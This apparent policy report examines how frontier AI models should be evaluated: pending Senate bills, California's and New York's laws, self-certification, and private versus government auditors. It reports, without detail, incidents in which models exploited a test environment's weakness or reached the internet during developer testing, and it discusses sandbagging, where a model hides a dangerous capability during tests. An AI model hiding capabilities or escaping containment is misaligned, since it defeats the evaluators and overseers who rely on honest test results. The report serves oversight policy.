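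On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory. That summer's incidents strengthened their case, but less than it might seem. OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents despite their agreements with CAISI, but a duty to submit finished models for testing might not have helped, because the failures happened while the companies were running their own tests. To catch the weaknesses behind these incidents, an evaluator would have needed access to the companies' internal systems.

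Developers might also benefit from a law. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. A statute could set out in advance what the government may ask companies for and when. But it would give companies real certainty only if Congress also limited the other powers officials can use to pressure them.

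### Objections and replies

Developers worry about their trade secrets. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would give licensed auditors full access to a large developer's records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. An evaluator working in a developer's office may overhear a conversation or see a research plan unrelated to safety, and cannot forget it.

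Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can limit evaluators to the systems they need, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and control what they take out of the building. Evaluators could also be required to wait before joining a competitor. The authors cite a rule that bars some senior American bank examiners, for a year, from paid work for a bank they have supervised. The parallel is inexact because that rule covers the supervised bank, not its rivals. But the authors point out that a developer's own employees may be able to move straight to a competitor. An evaluator under a strict waiting period could therefore pose a smaller risk than a departing engineer.

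The risk of theft is a stronger objection when the law requires a developer to hand over its model's weights. Every extra copy gives spies and criminals another target, and a government laboratory may not protect it as well as the developer does. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by testing the model on the developer's premises. The government would then depend on the developer's computers and would have to check that nobody had tampered with the tests. For a country's most valuable models, testing on the developer's premises may still be safer.

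Evaluations also take time. Engineers have to set up access, lawyers have to agree terms, and the release may have to wait. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company can reduce the work, and evaluators already inside the company don't have to start from scratch each time. Safety incidents can also cause delays. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed model development and caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is uncertain whether an outside evaluator would have prevented that incident, so developers cannot count on evaluations to save as much time as they take.

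The last worry is that staff may speak less freely to an inspector than to an invited evaluator, and may bring a lawyer. Evaluators benefit from informal talk because employees sometimes mention concerns that they have not raised with management. The possibility of court-ordered disclosure adds to the risk. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a report that a security consultant had prepared for it about a data breach. Agreements can require an evaluator to warn the developer about a legal demand and to ask the court for confidentiality, but they cannot guarantee that the court will grant it. Both AI pilots were voluntary, so they provide little evidence of how staff would behave under compulsion.

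A law can compel some kinds of cooperation more strictly than others. Congress could require developers to give evaluators on-site access to models and records, since the objections about secrets and theft matter most when material leaves the developer's premises. It could also give staff legal protection for what they tell evaluators, because the objection about candour matters most in interviews.

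### Two Senate bills

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the more far-reaching bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's stricter duties normally begin. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

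Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to give the programme whatever it needed, which could include their systems' code, training data, weights and design details. Nobody could deploy a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1m a day.

The bill does not require a pass mark, so a developer that had joined the programme and met every request could release a model that did badly in testing. But the bill does not limit how long testing may take or how many requests the department may make, so repeated requests could delay a launch.

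The department would run classified tests, including red teaming by specialists as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would give each developer a formal report on the risks, but the developer would not have to respond. The programme is also meant to inform Congress and to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

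The ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a system, so purely internal use would not trigger it. The duty to take part is broader, because it applies to anyone who develops a covered system for commercial use, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". Officials could probably ask for material on a model before its release, though the bill does not specify when in training the duty begins.

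Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, telling congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections.

Senate Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board and provide for 45 days' access to a model. If testers followed the British sequence of tests, that would leave about two and a half weeks for the deepest work, compared with two days under the White House's 30-day voluntary scheme.

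On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection blocked the bill but didn't show how many senators supported it. If either bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

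Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their frontier models, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do instead of by training compute. A new board of officials and outside experts, some of them from AI companies, would develop tests to decide which abilities count.

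The July bill would require developers to give access but let them decide what to do with the results. The law firm King & Spalding points out that a developer would not need approval to release a model and would not have to fix what the agency found. The agency would share security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary. Yet the fine for failing to give access, at least $100,000 a day, would run for every day the model was on the market without that guidance. If a developer missed the deadline, the size of its fine could therefore depend partly on how fast the agency worked. The developer could avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and giving access within seven days of a warning.

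Over a full year, the minimum fine would total $36.5m under Warner's July bill and $365m under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The smaller sum might not deter a company that expected to earn billions from a model. Courts could impose larger fines under either bill, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also makes deployment itself illegal.

### The evaluator's own duties

Anyone who takes custody of a powerful model becomes responsible for controlling it. OpenAI and Anthropic failed to control their models in the incidents that prompted the Commission's questions, and a similar case at Meta came to light in August 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI's models exploited a weakness in the test environment, while at Anthropic and Meta, errors in setting up the environment left the models a way to reach the internet.

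These were all the companies' own tests, but a government evaluator would face the same danger, and perhaps a greater one, since it often tests models without safeguards and may know them less well. It should check before each test that the environment is closed, because ordinary setup errors contributed to several of these cases. Someone should watch the test as it runs and be able to stop it. Anthropic did not notice its incidents at first, so evaluators also need to review their records afterwards. If a model reaches an outside system, the evaluator should promptly tell both the developer and the system's owner.

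Under strict isolation, a model cannot reach the internet, so evaluators cannot see everything it could do there. They can build simulated networks and websites, but these will never fully match the real ones. For the most dangerous abilities, a less realistic test is usually preferable to one that might harm someone outside it.

The evaluator must also protect the model from people who steal or misuse access. Stolen login details are one of the most common ways into an organisation, so evaluators need tight limits on who can use a model, vetted staff and a way to cut off access quickly. Charnock and colleagues also recommend logging what evaluators do. This conflicts with the EU rule that lets the Commission make a developer switch off such logs to keep the test questions secret. The evaluator could resolve this by keeping the logs itself and opening them to the developer only after a suspected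 breach.

The Senate texts cover these duties in less detail than the developer's. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes testing classified and has the programme recommend containment measures, but it has no specific rules for protecting the weights developers hand over. It also doesn't specify who pays if a government test damages someone else's systems. Warner's July bill requires a secure test environment and protects confidential information when researchers publish their work. It would also let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power networks, and their software suppliers test models in that environment before release. This would give them time to repair their own systems, but each additional user would make the environment harder to secure.

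## Can a developer certify its own model?

Governments that have written rules or guidance on testing AI mostly let companies check themselves. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Of these, 90 list self-assessment as a method and 30 allow for an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice, so they count in both groups.

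Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, although the paper's abstract counts only the EU. Most of the 136 specify a type of test but not what result would count as a failure. A company can therefore truthfully report that it ran the test even though nobody can tell whether the model passed.

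The survey counts each section of a document as one provision, which gives a long guidance paper more weight than a short statute. It also records written provisions, not what companies do. The figures show that self-assessment is common, but not whether it works.

### What "self-certification" can mean

People use the word for four arrangements, which differ in who writes the requirement and in what a false statement costs the company.

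| Arrangement | Who writes the requirement | Example | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publishing one's own test results** | Nobody, or the developer itself | The "system card" that a developer releases with a new model | No specific penalty, though general laws against deceiving customers or investors may apply |
| **Making a statement of compliance backed by penalties** | The developer, on topics that the law lists | California's and New York's laws on frontier models | Up to $1m per violation in California; in New York, up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones |
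| **Certifying against a government standard** | The government | Safety standards for American cars | A recall at the manufacturer's expense, and fines that grow with the number of vehicles, up to a cap |
| **Testing as the government's delegate** | The government | Boeing employees who check aircraft designs for the aviation regulator | Loss of the delegated role, and prosecution if the company deceives the regulator |

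Publishing test results is hardly certification, because the developer does not claim to have met any requirement. Outsiders can still check the results, though.

The reliability of a statement of compliance depends on the law that backs it. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives of listed American companies must personally certify their financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false one can face up to 20 years in prison and a $5m fine. The state AI laws penalise the company instead, so an executive who approves a false safety report risks much less than one who approves false accounts.

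When the government writes the standard, the company and the regulator can run the same test and compare results. China's content rules come close to this, since the state sets the pass marks. No government has yet written a comparable standard for dangerous capabilities.

Under delegation, company employees do much of the checking, but the regulator issues the approval, which gives the company's work the government's authority. The public may then believe that officials have examined something that only the company has seen.

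### What California and New York make developers state

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500m count as "large" developers and have heavier duties.

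California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. The company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the models it uses internally. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify how much outside assessment is enough.

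When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders took part. Smaller ones need only give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of risks from internal use.

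Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1m per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. But the developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The Act bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a company with revenue below $500m could lie about a catastrophic risk without being fined under it.

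Before the bill passed, lawmakers added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That $1m is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It now closely resembles California's SB 53. Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment also adopted California's $500m revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison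 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York goes further on registration and incident reporting. Large developers must file a statement of their identity and ownership with the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. But the final law left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also passed a broadly similar law, SB 315.

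### Trust without much verification

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined how California should put that approach into practice. Scott Singer led the work for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

The Carnegie report starts from a dilemma for lawmakers. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

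A year after the law passed, the report says California still has to work out basic design choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. One author has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so the authors know the subject well, but not all of them are detached from it.

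So far California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives risk summaries, but SB 53 gives no state body a right to test a model or inspect a developer's records. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of the law supports this claim. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, which would help an investigator who already had a reason to examine them.

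SB 53's incident rules also have a gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, or if it fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts in September 2026 how to change the definition to cover such cases.

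### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. According to the Associated Press, Trump described the arrangement as one in which companies "self-police". He also called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

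An outside auditor makes this stronger than a company's word alone, but the company hires the auditor, and the accord itself sets no legal penalty for a false statement. The auditor also needs a requirement to audit against. If the company designed the controls itself, a clean report means only that it follows its own rules, which may be poor.

### The case for letting developers certify themselves

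A developer knows its model better than anyone else. Its engineers know what went into the training data, have seen earlier versions fail and can test with full access. An outside team may spend weeks learning what the engineers already know.

Developers can also test models faster than a government can. They can run tests during training and repeat them after each change, whereas a government that had to approve every version would soon have a backlog. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, makes the related argument that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

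Government testers are also scarce. An office as small as CAISI could not thoroughly examine every new version of every frontier model. If developers certify their own models, officials can concentrate on the few that seem suspicious or especially dangerous.

Self-certification can also clarify who is liable. A company that has certified its own model can't later tell a court that a government inspector approved it, and officials don't have to defend a product they approved.

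These are good reasons to have developers do most of the testing. But a government can rely on their certificates only if developers set themselves demanding standards and report honestly on whether they meet them. Developers' published safety frameworks offer some evidence about those standards.

### How the developers' own standards scored

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who inside the company is responsible. They scored each company on each criterion, quoting the relevant passage and explaining their reasoning.

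Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Each commitment behind that 54% had already been made by at least one company, so the low scores can't all be due to an impossible benchmark.

The gap between the combined best practice and the median company was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. More than half of the companies scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Neither measure requires new science, and both are familiar in other high-risk industries. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice scored only 39%, but that may reflect the immaturity of the field.

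Most companies had almost no process for finding dangers outside familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Many companies also left themselves discretion by using phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which would allow the industry to lower its standards together. Some had weakened commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

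Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company's score depends on how detailed its framework is, not on how careful the company is. The scores also involve judgement, and the benchmark builds on earlier work by one of the researchers. They published the grades just before SB 53 took effect, so the grades don't show what developers write when their frameworks are legally enforceable.

Even so, the results weaken the argument about liability. A court can't easily find that a company broke a promise to "consider" something, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. Developers may well know their models best, but these documents often contain too few firm commitments for outsiders to hold them to.

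### Cars: a standard, spot checks and recalls

American car makers have certified their own vehicles since the 1960s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards, and manufacturers declare that each vehicle meets them and can then sell it without government approval. Many of the standards set numerical limits. In one braking test, for example, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres.

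NHTSA buys some new cars from dealers and tests them. If a car fails, or if a safety defect emerges later, the manufacturer must tell owners and repair the car for free. The agency estimated in 2015 that safety technologies, many of them covered by its standards, had saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. The estimate is good evidence for the technologies and the standards but weaker evidence for self-certification, because European countries, which require official approval before sale, have also made cars much safer.

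The system works less well for dangers that aren't measured by any standard. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers had known about problems with the switch for about a decade. The company's compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths.

In a June 2015 audit of NHTSA's role in this, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency collected poor data and analysed them badly. NHTSA had received a 2007 report in which a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to airbags that failed to open, but its staff did not follow up on the link.

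The agency fined General Motors $35m, then the legal maximum, when the company's annual revenue was about $155bn. Congress later tripled the limit. General Motors also paid $900m to settle a criminal case, so prosecution was a far greater financial threat than the regulator's fine.

### Volkswagen: a model that behaved during the test

The Volkswagen case involved emissions, and American law does require a government emissions certificate before a car is sold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied largely on manufacturers' own tests and repeated some of them.

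Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emissions controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road. The EPA said in its September 2015 notice of violation that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

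Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the cheating, because the cars would have passed again. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. California's air regulator and the EPA then investigated for more than a year. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception only after the regulators said they would not approve its next models without an explanation.

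Volkswagen had a precise standard to meet and risked a penalty of about $18bn, based on the legal maximum of $37,500 for each of the 482,000 cars in the first notice. It still cheated for several years, presumably because it did not expect to be caught. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3bn in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of a much larger settlement with owners and regulators.

Frontier models raise a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues mention "sandbagging", in which a model conceals a dangerous capability during a test. Volkswagen's engineers knew about their software, but a developer might not know that its model was sandbagging and could sign a false certificate in good faith. SB 53 would not punish such a statement if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

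### Boeing: company employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed selected employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. It could not easily hire enough specialists to do all this work itself, and the same difficulty is an argument for letting AI developers test their own models.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

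The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

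The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. Delegating certification work to Boeing had left the agency dependent on a company it was supposed to supervise, and the Boeing employees who did that work for the FAA had a conflict of interest.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and in January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5bn. Less than a tenth of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. By then Congress had passed a law that gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf and barred companies from interfering with their work. An AI regulator that delegated testing to developers would need similar protections from the start, as well as enough experts of its own to recognise when something was missing.

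### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

In the car industry, self-certification worked best where the government had set a measurable standard, checked real products afterwards and could impose penalties larger than the gain from cheating. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

Regulators mostly lack a measurable standard for certifying models. They can count how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests, as China does, or check whether a company has restricted access to its weights, but they have no agreed test for whether a model gives too much help to someone making a biological weapon. In California and New York, and largely under the EU's Code of Practice, developers choose the thresholds they then claim to have met.

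Evaluators can check models after release, and the European Commission can demand deeper access than customers have. The two states' laws give officials no comparable right. Evaluators also need tests that a model can't easily recognise, much as the West Virginia researchers needed to test on a real road.

A recall would also work differently for AI models than for cars. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, faster than any car maker could repair its vehicles. But the developer can't take back weights that thousands of people have copied. Some of the harms that worry regulators might also be irreversible, in which case a recall after the first accident would come too late.

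Penalties deter cheating only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain. Suppose a company would gain $50m by releasing a model a month early, and regulators detect one false statement in five. The fine would have to exceed $250m. California can impose at most $1m per violation, so the state would have to prove more than 250 violations. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which exceeds $250m if turnover is above about $8.3bn, but the Commission would still have to detect the breach.

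Developers can still usefully certify narrower facts. A company could state that it ran a named test on a particular version of a model, that the version on sale has the safeguards it tested, and that it has reported every incident it knows of. An inspector with access to the records could check each claim. A claim that the model is safe is much harder to check, because there is no agreement on what a developer would have to show.

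California may soon rely less on developers' own standards. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that it, rather than companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Until lawmakers act on these proposals, SB 53 will still hold each large developer to a framework it wrote itself.

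## Should private auditors or the government do the testing?

If a developer's own statement is not enough, someone else has to check it. The developer could hire an auditor, the government could license or assign a private evaluator, or government staff could do the testing themselves. The tests might be much the same in each case, but the arrangements differ in who selects the evaluator, who pays, who reads the full report and who can end the job.

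| | Auditor hired by the developer | Private evaluator licensed or assigned by government | Government staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects** | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed firms, or a public body that assigns one | The agency |
| **Who pays** | The developer | The developer directly, or all developers through a common fund | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |
| **Who sees the full report** | The developer, and anyone else named in the contract or the law | The developer and, if the rules require it, the government at the same time | The agency, which may classify parts of it |
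| **Who can dismiss the evaluator** | The developer | The developer may be able to switch firms, and the government can revoke a licence | The agency's political superiors |

METR's and Redwood Research's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI were close to the first design, because the companies decided whom to admit and on what terms. CAISI and UK AISI are examples of the third design. The middle column includes both licensing evaluators and assigning them to developers. Licensing keeps out unqualified evaluators, but a developer can still pick the most lenient licensed one unless evaluators are assigned.

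A developer that receives the report first can argue over the wording before anyone else knows what the evaluator found.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it checks has a reason to keep them happy. Even without a bribe, it can give a company the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result, narrow the scope of a test, or describe a failure as an area for improvement. A strict auditor may lose clients to lenient ones, and over time the lenient ones get most of the work.

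Financial auditors have faced a conflict of interest for decades because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25m for the audit and $27m for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress then passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the job of choosing the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

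A listed American company that changes its auditor must tell investors and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor. The departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. Lawmakers could easily adopt the same rule for AI, which would make it harder for a developer to quietly drop a critical evaluator.

An AI evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for model access and staff time, and the developer can withdraw both. Changing who pays would therefore remove only part of the conflict of interest, unless the law also guaranteed access.

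### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year, and the plants chose and paid the auditors.

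The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, engineers from independent technical institutes measured the same pollutants again at some of the plants, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

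Under the old system, many auditors gave readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. This suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives, and that replacing the auditors would have achieved little.

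Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the heaviest polluters cutting the most. An audit system can therefore change what companies do as well as what they report.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and the accuracy bonus together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied only one of these reforms could not expect the whole effect.

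### How far the result carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge every frontier developer a fee and use the money to pay the evaluators, so no developer would pay its own evaluator directly.

Random assignment works less well in a small market. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but if four evaluators rotated among five developers, each would meet the same companies repeatedly. An evaluator might also hope to work for one of them later. Rotation would also lose expertise. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring only because it knew the company's systems in detail, and a newly assigned team would have to learn them from scratch. One answer is to assign an evaluator for a fixed term of two or three years, during which the developer can't remove it. Evaluators would have time to learn the systems, and the developer still couldn't choose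 its own evaluator.

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI testing. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get roughly the same number, but two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. A second test could still catch an evaluator who skipped work or misreported results, and it could show whether the model still scores low when testers try harder. But disagreement alone would not prove dishonesty, and tying anyone's pay to it would be risky.

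Gujarat's auditors also measured plants against a legal limit, and the regulator could order plants to close. Frontier developers mostly write their own limits. An honest auditor would still provide useful, accurate reports on whether a developer had kept to them, but the developer would have less reason to change than a factory owner facing closure.

So the trial is strong evidence that audited companies shouldn't choose or pay their auditors when the auditors have something definite to report on. It is much weaker evidence that the same change would bring a similar improvement in AI, where the measurements and limits are less certain.

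### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a private audit industry. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and several of his co-authors belong to organisations that already test models or could sell audits. They know the work well, but some of them would gain from a law requiring audits.

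They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's systems, practices, and claims about safety and security, with deep access to non-public information. The auditor would examine the whole company, and the audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

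| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| **AAL-2** | A view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
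| **AAL-3** | Stronger assurance across systems and organisation, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough verification to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would stop a company from presenting a light check as a thorough one. But even at AAL-2, the highest level that Brundage and colleagues consider feasible, an auditor could not rule out that a determined company had misled it. A government that needs to rule this out can't yet hire anyone able to do so, and its own staff would face the same technical obstacles.

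An audit finding would lapse if the developer changed the model or its safeguards in a way that undermined it. The proposal therefore includes periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

To protect independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly firm. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. The authors call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations don't commit to one. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

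### Are five developers enough for an audit industry?

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says all this is an elaborate system for very few companies. Her *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a detailed critique of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, notes that the blueprint assumes a private industry of assessors, which someone would have to create from scratch. With roughly five frontier developers, she argues, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

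The small number of clients also makes the payment problem worse. If three firms shared five clients, each would have one or two, and losing one could cost a firm half its income. A large accounting firm can afford to lose an awkward client much more easily.

Supporters of private auditing can reply that the number of companies understates how much testing is needed. Each developer releases several models and updates them often, and the most capable ones may be used internally for months before anyone outside sees them. An agency that could test five models a year would fall far behind.

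A rough calculation helps to judge this reply. If each of the five developers makes four major releases a year, and each release takes one team four weeks to test (about the maximum for the automated and manual stages of UK AISI's procedure), the work comes to 80 team-weeks a year, which two teams could do. Testing ten smaller updates per developer each year, at a week each, would require a third team. Keeping another team permanently inside each company would bring the total to eight teams, or around 80 people if each team had ten members.

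Some of these assumptions are optimistic, since a troubling result would lead to weeks of deeper testing. Still, an agency with UK AISI's budget could plausibly do this much work, though one with CAISI's could not. More than half of the staff would work inside the companies. The workload is therefore a weak reason to rule out government testing before release, but a stronger reason to use private evaluators for continuous assessment.

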